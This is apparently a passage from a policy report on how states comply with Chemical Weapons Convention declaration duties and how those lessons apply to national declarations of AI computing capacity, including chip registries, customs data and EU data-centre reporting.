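Myanmar, which the US government calls Burma, is a harder test because it received help before its first declaration was due. In February 2013, at the government's request, the Secretariat held a three-day workshop there on what the Convention would require. An American delegation offered further assistance in January 2015. Myanmar joined in August 2015 and a month later filed its initial declaration, which listed no chemical weapons or factories for making them.

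The U.S. Department of State concluded in 2022 that this declaration was false. It assessed that the military had run a mustard gas programme in the 1980s at a site near the village of Tonbo, where most of the original buildings still stood. American officials raised the matter repeatedly from August 2015, and in September 2020 they showed Myanmar photographs of the laboratory, the production equipment and an aerial bomb being filled. Civilian officials promised cooperation, but the military did not admit to the programme. The talks stopped after the coup of February 2021.

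If the American account is correct, concealment is the best explanation for Myanmar's missing weapons declaration. The site belonged to the state, so the government did not need a company's cooperation to declare it. Myanmar had received advice, and its officials had seen specific evidence. Still, the civilian government may have been willing to declare a programme that the army would not acknowledge. But much of the evidence comes from one government, and OPCW inspectors had not established the facts on site.

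The State Department also listed four undeclared industrial plants, three making urea fertiliser and one making methanol. The evidence for concealment is much weaker here, and it is hard to see what Myanmar would gain by hiding a fertiliser factory. The plants belonged to the Ministry of Energy, so a missing law is an unlikely explanation, but an official could easily fail to realise that a weapons treaty covered them. The American assessment also relied on the plants' probable capacity, but the duty to declare depends on actual production, so an idle plant might not have been declarable.

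Myanmar could therefore have left out a weapons site on purpose and a fertiliser plant through ignorance. Describing the country as simply unwilling or simply unable to declare would probably be wrong about one of the two omissions.

### The scholarly dispute over non-compliance

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether states break treaties mainly because they cannot comply or because they gain by not complying. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took the first position, known as the managerial view. They argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and feel bound by legal obligations, and because officials save effort by following an established rule. They attributed most failures to comply to ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time it takes to change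 domestic practice. They therefore recommended openness, discussion and technical help, and regarded sanctions as costly and seldom effective.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), a leading statement of the enforcement view, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that good compliance may only show that a treaty requires little. They called a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently than they would without it, and shallow if it does not. States can keep a shallow treaty without any threat of punishment, but they have more to gain by cheating on a deep one, so it needs a stronger penalty. In the simplest version of the argument, a state complies when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule.

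Each view predicts a different pattern in the declaration record. If states fail to declare mainly because they lack capacity, failures should be most common in states with small offices, and states should answer the questions for which they have data. If incentives matter more, failures should be most common where declaring would expose a state to inspection.

The managerial prediction fits the record on punctuality better. The states that file forecasts are mostly industrial countries with plants open to inspection, and they are on time far more often than other filers, which have less to expose. States also answered most of the Secretariat's early questions about data that affected inspections, but few of its questions about missing or inconsistent transfer information. If governments had mainly been avoiding inspection, both patterns should have been reversed.

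The long disagreements over concentration limits and site boundaries also show the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe, and may have led some governments to leave out plants in good faith.

But incapacity is a poor explanation for the United States, or for Denmark's repeated delays of about two weeks. It also fits badly with what happened in early 2000, when the Director-General wrote to 32 foreign ministers about their overdue initial declarations and Liechtenstein and Swaziland filed within two weeks. The letters offered help, but two weeks is little time to build a national reporting system. The main obstacle in those two countries may have been that no senior person had asked for the declaration.

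The enforcement view can explain this kind of neglect. If missing a deadline carries no penalty, a busy ministry may not do even a few days' work to meet it. But by the same reasoning, states should file only when they benefit from it, and 90 states declared activities for 2024 even though they faced no automatic penalty for staying silent. Habit, reputation and a sense of legal duty seem to matter too, as the managerial view holds.

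Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about depth is harder to answer. For a country with no inspectable plants, an annual declaration may consist of a few import totals. Filing it on time requires almost no policy change, so its punctuality is weak evidence of how the country would behave if a declaration could reveal something damaging. Admitting to a weapons programme is a far deeper commitment. Syria's repeated amendments and the American allegations against Myanmar both concern that kind of admission, and ignorance of the forms can explain little in either case.

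The 1998 Act that finally enabled the United States to declare its industry also weakened the country's commitment by restricting two of the strongest ways of checking whether a declaration is true. Levy pointed out that the Act lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, which the Convention does not allow. It also bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

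Neither view has been fully tested, because states have rarely faced a serious penalty under the Convention. The Conference first suspended a member's rights in April 2021, when it suspended Syria's for using chemical weapons and failing to meet the Executive Council's demands, a far more serious matter than a late industry declaration.

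## How the treaty organisation responded, and whether it worked

The OPCW has used publicity, reminders and help to obtain late and missing declarations. Its published reports record no penalty over an industry declaration. It obtained most of the overdue initial declarations by helping individual governments, first in 2000 and again in 2013 and 2014. Annual declarations became more punctual more than six years after the Council asked for this, and the cause is still unclear.

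| Response | What the OPCW did |
|---|---|
| Publicity | Named the states that had filed nothing (1998); later published filing dates for each state |
| Reminders | Wrote to foreign ministers (2000); writes to all states every year; phones and emails some of them |
| Help | Ran an assistance project (2000) and an action plan on national laws (2003); trains officials; opened a secure electronic channel (2014) |
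| Penalties | None for an industry declaration |

### Naming the missing states, then helping them

In 1998, at the Executive Council's request, the Secretariat drew up a list of 34 states that had not filed declarations. The list seems to have achieved little, because the backlog was no smaller a year later.

In 2000, when the Secretariat began a project to help these states file, the backlog fell from 34 states to five. The drop was too large and sudden to be chance, but it is less clear how much of it came from the project and how much from the Director-General's letters to foreign ministers. Many of these states also had little or no industry to report, so a little help was enough for them to file.

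A second drive in 2013 had a similar result. At the end of 2012 nine states still owed an initial industry declaration, and Kiribati's had been due since November 2000. According to a US State Department report reproduced by Iran Watch, the Secretariat could not carry out its verification tasks in states that had not filed. During 2012 the Secretariat had discussed declarations with two of the nine, Cape Verde and Guinea-Bissau, and both filed in 2013. Of the seven it had not met, only Tuvalu filed that year. This is weak evidence that the meetings helped, because a government that agrees to meet may already be more ready to file, but it is consistent with what happened in 2000.

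The OPCW's *Status Report on Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2014), issued in January, attributed the progress to a decision to concentrate on these states. Haiti filed in May 2014, eight years late. By the end of 2014, 188 of 190 states had sent an initial declaration, according to the OPCW (2015), and by the end of 2018 only Tonga's industry declaration was still missing.

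### The 2003 action plan on national laws

By October 2003 many states still lacked the implementing law or the National Authority that Article VII of the Convention requires. That month the Conference approved an action plan, according to a US diplomatic cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop. The plan gave states until November 2005 to pass their laws.

Many states missed that date, and the Conference adopted follow-up decisions. In its November 2007 decision, it asked the Director-General to contact states that had not met their obligations and had told the Secretariat about their difficulties. He was to encourage them, explain what help was available and report back to the Council. The request did not cover governments that had never described their difficulties, although they may have needed the help most.

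Delegations had to bargain even over this wording. Another cable, in Scoop's *Cablegate* collection, describes the talks of October 2007. Germany objected to prioritising states with chemical industries because it did not want to rank states in need. The Dutch delegation warned that without a decision it would make no voluntary contributions to the work.

The OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2008) records that the Council saw "considerable progress" on national laws by September 2007. But the plan had no lasting effect on punctuality. The number of states declaring late fell from 48 for 2003 to 26 for 2005, then rose to 47 for 2007. The laws probably did not cause the fall, because laws do not normally lapse after two years and their effect should have lasted. They may still have made declarations more complete, which the count of late filers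 does not measure.

### What the Council asked for in 2007

The Council dealt directly with late declarations in a decision of 27 November 2007 (EC-51/DEC.1). Larry Denyer, an American delegate, had led the negotiations and reported that they reached consensus on 19 October. According to a cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* collection, India told the Council in early November that it still lacked final instructions, so adoption had to wait for the next session.

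| Who | What the Council asked |
|---|---|
| All states | File annual declarations on time |
| States that had reported nothing to declare but since found declarable activities | File by 30 March 2008, and on time after that |
| States that had declared activities at first but sent no annual declarations | File by 30 March 2008, and on time after that |
| States that expect to be late | Tell the Secretariat as early as possible, explain why and say whether they want help |
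| The Secretariat | Publicise the requirements at regional meetings and elsewhere, and report to the Council |

The Council also asked states in the second and third rows to say by 30 March 2008 whether they would welcome help. All of this depends on states recognising that the description fits them and coming forward. None of the states that declared activities for 2011, 2012 or 2013 said it belonged in the second row. The Secretariat placed only Swaziland in the third, and Swaziland had not filed by June 2014, more than six years after the date the Council set.

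States have also largely ignored the request to warn of delays. The OPCW received explanations from 15 of the 30 states that sent at least part of their 2011 declarations late. The share fell to 11 of 33 for 2012 and five of 18 for 2017. For 2023 to 2025, no more than three states a year gave notice before the deadline. The older figures may include explanations sent after the deadline, which the recent figures exclude, so some of the apparent decline could come from how they were counted.

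The organisation also offered to help states file on time, but none asked for help in 2012, 2013 or the first five months of 2014. A system that relied on requests would therefore have helped nobody in that period. Officials may have been embarrassed to ask, or may have thought they could manage.

### Reminders, training and the secure channel

The Secretariat writes to every state each January or February about the spring deadline. In September 2012 and September 2018 it also wrote about the forecasts due that autumn, but its reports mention no such letter for 2013 or 2024. Of the states that submitted forecasts, 86 per cent were on time in 2012 and 80 per cent in 2013, compared with 96 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2024. An extra letter may therefore persuade no states, or two or three, to declare on time. The 2012 letter went out on 26 September, only six days before the first deadline.

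Training reaches fewer states but deals with more of the problem. The Secretariat promoted the 2007 decision at nine events in 2013, including regional meetings, courses in The Hague and technical visits to Indonesia and the Philippines. Indonesia filed its declaration more than three weeks early the following March, but its declaration for 2024 was four months late. One country's record is weak evidence, but staff turnover could easily undo the benefit of a visit within a few years.

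The Secretariat also publishes the date on which each state filed each part of its declaration. These dates are more informative than the 1998 list because they show whether a state was a day late or a year late. Publishing them has led to little public criticism of late states. When the Council considered the year-end report for 2025, the OPCW recorded only that the Council had "noted" it, and mentioned no statement by any delegation. At least six of the Council's 41 members at that session had been late with their own declarations for 2024: Belgium, Denmark, Ecuador, Guatemala, Lithuania and Nigeria.

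The OPCW developed the secure electronic channel in response to the reasons states gave for their delays. Of the 15 states that explained late declarations for 2011, 12 cited only logistical difficulties in getting the documents to The Hague. Governments traditionally send classified declarations by diplomatic pouch, a sealed official consignment, and the OPCW (2025) still describes the pouch as a possible cause of delay. The OPCW started work on the channel, called the Secure Information Exchange, in 2012 and announced that it would be ready in July 2014 (OPCW, 2014).

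States took up the channel slowly. The OPCW (2015) counted 28 registered states, and 66 had registered by the end of 2024. Not all registered states use it, however. Forty-four states sent their declarations for 2017 through the channel, but only 41 did so for 2023, fewer than half of those that declared activities.

The channel may have helped most with forecasts. Only 80 per cent of states submitted the Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts due in November 2013 on time, and every state that gave a reason for a late forecast that year blamed logistics. By November 2017, with the channel open, 98 per cent were on time. The OPCW does not compare users with non-users, so the improvement may have had other causes. Faster delivery would not do much about the longest delays either. Slow delivery can explain a delay of a week, but ten of the states that declared for 2023 were more than a month late.

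### Why more states met the deadline in 2014

After the 2007 decision, between 34 and 47 states were late with their declarations in each of the six annual rounds covering activities from 2007 to 2012. The number fell to 22 for 2013. The number of states that declared on time, which later filings cannot change, shows that the improvement was real.

| Declarations for | Deadline | States on time |
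|---|---|---|
| 2010 | March 2011 | 54 |
| 2011 | March 2012 | 55 |
| 2012 | March 2013 | 56 |
| 2013 | March 2014 | 71 |
| 2016 | March 2017 | 76 |
| 2017 | March 2018 | 75 |

The June edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2014) gave on-time rates of 65 per cent for 2012 and 89 per cent for 2013, and called the increase "remarkable". Those figures overstate the rise, because the Secretariat had waited 14 months for late declarations for 2012 but only two months for those for 2013. With the counts of late declarations from the latest series, the rates are about 59 and 76 per cent, a rise of 17 points instead of 24.

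The 2013 deadline fell on Easter Sunday, but this explains little of the change, because just as few states had met the two previous deadlines, which fell on ordinary weekdays. The holiday may have made Italy and Norway late, as both had filed on time the year before. Brazil was missing from the on-time lists for 2011 and 2012, then filed three days early for 2013.

The Secretariat attributed the rise in the number of states declaring on time to its reminders, meetings, training and follow-up by phone and email. Most of these had begun well before the rise.

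| Possible cause | When it began | Does the timing fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The Council's decision | November 2007 | No, six rounds passed first |
| Electronic files on disc | Planned from late 2008, according to CBW Events | No |
| Meetings with repeatedly late states | Early 2010 | Poorly, since late counts stayed at 38 or more through the 2012 declarations |
| Regional meetings and courses | Before 2012 | Poorly, with nine events in both 2012 and 2013 |
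| Phone and email follow-up | First reported in June 2014 | Yes, if it was new |
| Attention to the OPCW over Syria | Autumn 2013 | Yes, but nothing links it to filing |
| Secure electronic channel | July 2014 | No, it opened after the deadline, though a pilot had ended in November 2013 |

Persistent contact with individual offices is the best candidate explanation. The timing fits, and the same approach had just worked on overdue initial declarations. However, staff may have been phoning late states for years before anyone mentioned it in a report. The OPCW was also unusually prominent that winter because Syria had joined the Convention and the organisation had won the Nobel Peace Prize, so ministries that had neglected the subject might have paid it more attention. The published record does not show which explanation is right.

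### Why "eight of 16" is weak evidence

The Secretariat also credited its meetings when eight of the 16 states that were late for 2016 filed on time for 2017, but some late states would have done so without them. Suppose 32 states each have a 50% chance of missing any deadline, because an official falls ill or a company replies late. About 16 will be late in the first year, and about eight of those will be on time in the second, even if nobody contacts them.

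The total for the following year suggests that something like this was happening. Fifteen states were late for 2017. At most eight of them could also have been late for 2016, so at least seven were newly late. Almost as many states became late as stopped being late.

Recovery rates from other years give a rough idea of what to expect.

| Group | States | On time the next year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 days late for 2010 | 12 | 5 (42%) |
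| More than 30 days late for 2011 | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| More than 30 days late for 2012 | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Late for 2016 | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Late for 2023 | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Late for 2024 | 21 | 7 (33%) |

The Secretariat may have held fewer of these meetings recently. In its report for 2018, it said that it had met states that were late in the previous round, but in the report for 2024, the OPCW said only that it "stands ready" to meet them. If the meetings worked, holding fewer of them could explain why the recovery rate fell from eight of 16 states to five of 20. Chance could also explain it: if the true rates were equal, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in nine.

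To test properly whether the meetings worked, the Secretariat would need to compare the late states it met with similar ones it did not. It could have done this in 2012, when it met ten of the 26 states that had been more than 30 days late at least twice since the Council's decision. It reported that ten states in this category filed on time for 2011, but not how many of them it had met. Separate results for the states it met and the 16 it did not would have been more informative, although the comparison could still mislead if the Secretariat had chosen to meet the easiest or hardest cases.

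Random selection would remove that problem. The Secretariat could phone a randomly chosen half of the previous year's late states in January and the other half only after the deadline. It would need to repeat this for several years because the groups would be small. If calls raised the on-time share from 30 to 50 per cent, two groups of ten would differ by only two states a year on average.

### Penalties the Convention allows

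The Convention also allows stronger responses. Under Article IX, one state can ask the Council to obtain a formal clarification from another. If the first state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and a group of experts can then examine the evidence, according to IDSA (2013), an Indian research institute. Five European states used this procedure to question Russia on 5 March 2026, and the Council's chairperson forwarded their request the same day. That case and the earlier one against Sudan both came up under the agenda item on chemical weapons use. States have rarely, if ever, used the procedure over an industry declaration, perhaps because it means publicly challenging another government to obtain figures that the Secretariat can request by letter.

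Under Article XII, the Conference can suspend a state's rights, but the Council must normally first ask the state to correct the problem within a set time. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to do so, in a decision, reported by HSToday, on the possession and use of chemical weapons. Syria did not comply, and the Conference suspended its rights in April 2021. The Council could in principle treat a long-overdue industry declaration the same way. In 2007 it set a deadline for states like Swaziland, but the OPCW's reports on late filing mention no proposal to suspend anyone who missed it.

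The Conference can also refer cases of particular gravity to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. A concealed weapons plant might qualify, but late import totals would not.

States accepted a much firmer rule for unpaid dues. Under Article VIII, a state loses its vote in the OPCW once its unpaid dues reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years, unless the Conference accepts that the cause was beyond the state's control. The rule applies without a complaint from another state or a finding by the Council that the debtor acted in bad faith.

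The response to missed weapons-destruction deadlines fell between these extremes. Several states with stockpiles could not finish destroying them by April 2007, and the Conference granted extensions, with the United States given until April 2012. In return, these states accepted close supervision. Between mid-2007 and mid-2008, India, Libya, Russia, the United States and one unnamed state reported their progress to all four regular Council sessions, and Council representatives visited an American destruction plant at Anniston, Alabama. The United States did not finish until 2023, but it never lost its rights.

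| Failure | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| Two years of unpaid dues | Automatic loss of the vote, with exceptions |
| Missed deadline for destroying weapons | An extension, regular progress reports and visits |
| Late industry declaration | A late date in a published list |

### Whether the mild approach made lateness cheap

The strongest argument against automatic penalties is that the Secretariat does not know which of the states that file nothing owe a declaration. It could easily penalise a state that files three months late, because the filing proves that the state had something to declare, but it could not easily penalise one that never files. A government that had missed the deadline would then have a reason never to file, and the Secretariat would lose the data. Penalties for unpaid dues do not create this problem, because the OPCW sets each state's bill and so knows which states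 owe money.

Penalties could also encourage hasty declarations. An office facing the loss of its vote on 31 March might send whatever figures it had, and the Secretariat would count an incomplete declaration as on time. The mild approach has also had some success. Most overdue initial declarations eventually arrived, and the number of states declaring on time rose by 20 between the declarations for 2012 and 2016, without any suspensions.

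But part of that gain has since been lost, and more than half of the states that were late for 2024 had been late before. Several are rich countries that need no help. They have little reason to change, since being late has no consequences for them and their fellow Council members may also be late.

Neither argument is conclusive, because the OPCW has never penalised a state for a late industry declaration. Supervision of the kind it used for weapons destruction would be less risky than suspension, and the Council could limit it to long delays by states with declared plants. For 2024, only Kuwait and Serbia declared a Schedule 1 facility or a plant site for scheduled chemicals more than 30 days late, so a rule requiring such states to explain the delay in person would have applied only to those two.

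## What a state would need to know to declare its computing capacity

A government that had to declare its computing capacity would need to know how many AI chips the country holds, where they are and who controls them. Under some proposals it would also have to report what the owners do with them. No ordinary public record gives the number of chips. The nearest real test is in the European Union, which has required data centres to report their energy use since 2024. In the first round, 770 of an estimated 2,199 sites reported, and no member state could supply a full count of its own data centres.

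### What the proposals would have states declare

International proposals for controlling AI hardware are still at a conceptual or early negotiating stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include a registry of where AI chips are, six would track the production of new chips, and five would require reports on how owners use their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter such a system through declarations that states make when they join, which would serve the same purpose as initial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

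The proposals differ over who should report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a registry in which chip owners and data-centre operators list their chips and where they keep them. It also suggests registering data centres above a certain size, for example 1 megawatt, which is enough power for about 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many proposals use as a unit of computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes starting with manufacturers, who would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare those reports with customs papers, shipping documents and the purchase records of large users.

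*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes a registry of chip transfers that could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This would spare most governments any work at first. But five of the six are American and the other is Taiwanese, so the registry would miss chips that Chinese firms design and make for themselves. It also would not record resales unless resellers reported too.

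The most treaty-like text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligent AI. Their draft gives states 120 days to inventory their chips, four times as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an initial declaration. It cites the Convention and its American implementing law as precedents. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility.

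Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would reach university laboratories and medium-sized firms. Two other proposals, both from 2025, set higher thresholds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require licences starting at 10^17 operations a second, and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^18. Those figures correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The threshold determines whether a small office has to find a few large buildings or search the whole economy for server rooms.

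These drafts cover cheating in much more detail than late or careless paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison has categories for illegal chip trade and hidden data centres, but none for a state that joins and then files nothing. They deliberately left out institutional design and the response to violations, which may partly explain the gap. Scher and colleagues would supplement mandatory reports with supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and would pressure states through sanctions. Those tools are better suited to a government that hides its chips than to one that has never counted them.

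### Which states host large sites, and who runs them

Most of the capacity is in very few countries. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories 9,946 data centres and estimates which were mainly for AI. The United States had 67 per cent of the AI-oriented capacity in 2024. If companies carry out their published plans, it will have 73 per cent by 2030, and the ten largest national markets will together have 93 per cent.

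| Country | Projected AI-oriented capacity in 2030 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.3 GW | 73% |
| China | 2.5 GW | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1.4 GW | 3% |
| All countries | 48.5 GW | 100% |

The Chinese figure is probably too low, because the inventory relies on public evidence and Chinese operators publish less. The remaining 7 per cent, outside the ten largest markets, comes to about 3.4 gigawatts, enough to power some 2.4 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. An agreement that covered only the ten largest hosts would therefore leave out a lot of hardware, even if it captured nearly all of the largest sites.

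Many states would have little or nothing to declare at first. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported a count of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres). Only 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had hardware for training AI. The count excludes private and government clusters, so a country missing from it may still hold some chips. Africa has more than 140 commercial data centres of all kinds in operation, 64 of them in South Africa, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). Until recently Amazon and Microsoft had no data centres of their own in Africa outside South Africa, and African firms and researchers mostly rented computing power in Europe or the United States.

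Where a smaller state does host a large site, a foreign company often runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries. American companies operated 18 per cent of these projects by number and 48 per cent by investment value. Among projects that sources linked to AI, the American share by value was 56 per cent.

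In 26 countries, American firms accounted for all the investment that the researchers could link to an operator. Chinese firms accounted for all of it in eight others, mainly in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Senegal, Zambia and Bangladesh. A National Authority for computing in one of these countries might have to get most of its figures from a single foreign company, though it would have few firms to question. The company's home government could also claim jurisdiction over it and ask for the same figures.

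The larger problem may be working out whom to ask. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects (36 per cent by value). A government can find out more than researchers who rely on news articles and company announcements, but only if it has the legal power to ask and the staff to do so.

### What ordinary records show

Governments and companies already keep records that bear on computing capacity. Each was designed for another purpose.

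| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customs entries | Value and origin of imported computers and parts | The number of AI chips, and any made at home |
| Power connections | Maximum supply to a site | What the power is for, and electricity generated on site |
| Building permits | Location, floor area, cooling and generators | The equipment inside, and sometimes the operator |
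| Company filings | Total spending and revenue | The split between AI and other services, and between countries |
| Cloud contracts | How many chips a customer rented and for how long | Chips the provider uses itself, and what the customer ran on them |

Electricity use is the best starting point for finding large sites because an AI data centre draws a lot of power day and night. Satellite images can also reveal these sites by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge both methods fairly reliable down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, provided that nobody is hiding the site. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. At 100 kilowatts, the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use at least as much electricity. A declaration threshold of 16 H100s is far too low to check with either method.

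Some large sites will not appear in full in the electricity company's records either, because their owners are building gas turbines to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. Xie and colleagues project that on-site generation will supply 20 per cent of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. In Texas, on-site generation accounts for just over half of the planned additional capacity. An official who relied on grid connections there would miss a large part of the growth. The official might find the missing capacity in permits for the turbines, but a different office often holds them.

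Even a thorough search of public records often doesn't settle whether a building is for AI. Xie and colleagues examined 2,280 records on 451 candidate sites and found evidence specific enough to settle the question for 181. They treated the rest as unresolved, and used features such as power density and liquid cooling to estimate which of them were likely to be for AI. One of the four largest campuses in their projections, Wildcat Ridge in Pennsylvania, has no publicly disclosed operator.

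Companies organise their filings by business line and seldom by location. The large American cloud companies do not separate AI from their other cloud revenue, and the exact distribution of their data centres between countries is not public, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Sales figures can also mislead about where goods go. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025 attributed 18 per cent of revenue to Singapore, where many customers handle their invoices, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent.

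Cloud contracts come closest to a count of chips, because providers commonly bill by the hour for each chip. But a customer can divide its work among several providers, and the contract may be with a subsidiary in another country. The contract also shows what the customer rented, but not what it trained.

Together, these sources show who owns chips better than they show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to an owner. The facilities it had identified housed only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a determined government could do better. The gap is still awkward for a treaty between states, because a state has to declare what is on its territory, and the best existing data are about companies that operate in dozens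 of countries.

### Tariff codes and smuggled chips

The tariff codes in customs records are too broad to identify AI chips, just as they are for scheduled chemicals. In the Harmonized System, an AI processor imported on its own falls under 8542.31, along with the processors in phones and washing machines. Once it is mounted on a circuit board, it usually falls under a code for computer parts or units. Inside a server it falls under 8471.50, together with servers that host websites. None of these six-digit codes is specific to AI.

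Officials also can't work out the number of AI chips from the quantities in customs records, because a server with eight chips counts as one computer. A country that imports 1,000 servers could have acquired 8,000 AI chips or none, and officials would need the invoices or model numbers to tell. A high price per server is a useful clue, since AI servers cost many times as much as ordinary ones.

A chip may also cross several borders before it is used. A firm in Taiwan can make the processor, a factory in a second country can build it into a server, and a distributor in a third can sell it to a data centre in a fourth. As with chemicals, the importing and exporting states could then name different trading partners and use different codes for the same goods.

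The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The width of that range shows how hard it is to count smuggled chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips after relabelling them and misdescribing them in the shipping papers.

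A buyer of smuggled chips has a reason not to report them to its National Authority. A country the chips passed through may have records of them arriving but not leaving, so it could mistakenly declare them as part of its own stock. Malaysia has partly addressed this problem since July 2025 by requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship advanced AI chips of American origin. This gives its officials a record specific to AI chips, at least for traders who obey the rule.

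### How Europe's data-centre reporting went

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their energy use, water use and other figures every year. This requirement is a good test of administrative capacity because the sites are large, most are legal businesses with electricity bills, and the governments are richer and better staffed than most. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) gives the results of the first round, which covered 2023.

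| Member state | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Other 20 states | 718 | 127 | 18% |
| All 27 states | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The assessment contains no usable data from six member states: Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. In five others, only one or two sites reported. The 35 per cent is not quite a compliance rate, because some of the 770 data centres that reported were too small to be required to, and nobody knows how many of the estimated 2,199 were large enough. The consultants took their estimates mainly from a commercial directory in which data centres list themselves voluntarily. Like the OPCW Secretariat, the Commission did not know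 how many declarations it should have received.

Governments were responsible for some of the failure. At the end of January 2025, three states had not named the representative operators needed to use the database, and 21 had not passed the necessary national legislation, according to *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres. Operators also could not file until their government issued a reference number, and in September 2024 governments had not yet set up a way to issue one, according to *EED reporting limps out of the gate* (Dietrich, 2024). Ireland's government told operators to report straight away while the directive was still being written into Irish law (*Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*, Government of Ireland, 2025).

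Germany and the Netherlands had national laws early, with penalties for operators that did not comply. Together they received reports from 65 per cent of their estimated data centres, compared with 23 per cent in the other 25 states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, too, states with laws were more likely to have filed declarations. The laws may not explain the whole gap, because Germany also requires reports from smaller sites, which inflates its share somewhat, and a government that legislates early may be better organised.

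The refusals are more worrying for a compute declaration. Dietrich found that several of the largest cloud companies would not report to the database or give figures to the firms that rented them space. They also told those firms not to report any building where a cloud company was the only tenant. The cloud companies feared that governments would publish the data, as the Netherlands had done. More than half the sites that did report were colocation centres, where one company provides the building, power and cooling and others bring the computers. The landlord may not know what chips its tenants have installed, and its contract may forbid it to share what it does know.

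Many of the reports that arrived were faulty. The consultants found consistent figures for 77 per cent of the sites on the measures they checked, and some sites had apparently run at full load for more than the 8,760 hours in a year. The form asked about server capacity, but the measure relied on benchmarks for ordinary processors and could not capture the performance of AI servers. Europe's database would therefore have been a poor guide to its AI chips even if every operator had filed.

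A second round did not solve these problems. According to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025), 104 data centres in the Netherlands reported for 2024, up by 24 from the first round, while estimates of the total ranged from 184 to 289. Just over a quarter of the 104, which held almost half the reported floor space, left out their energy use. The institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) described continuing doubts about coverage, quality and confidentiality. Two years of law and guidance have not produced a reliable list of buildings, though the new scheme may improve with practice, as the early chemical declarations did.

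### What AI laws require developers to report

AI laws require different information. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. The model's technical documentation must include the amount of computing used, the training time and the energy consumed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but no inventory of chips.

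Both duties fall on the company that trains the model, wherever its computers are, so a state could host the training run and never receive a report. The closest thing to a compute declaration was a 2023 American executive order, which required companies to report the location and total power of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 H100 chips, or a 140-megawatt site. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

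### A 20-megawatt site

Suppose a foreign cloud company rents a 20-megawatt data centre in a small state and fills it with H100s. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the site holds about 14,000 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format long common in training. In practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site would perform

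14,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations.

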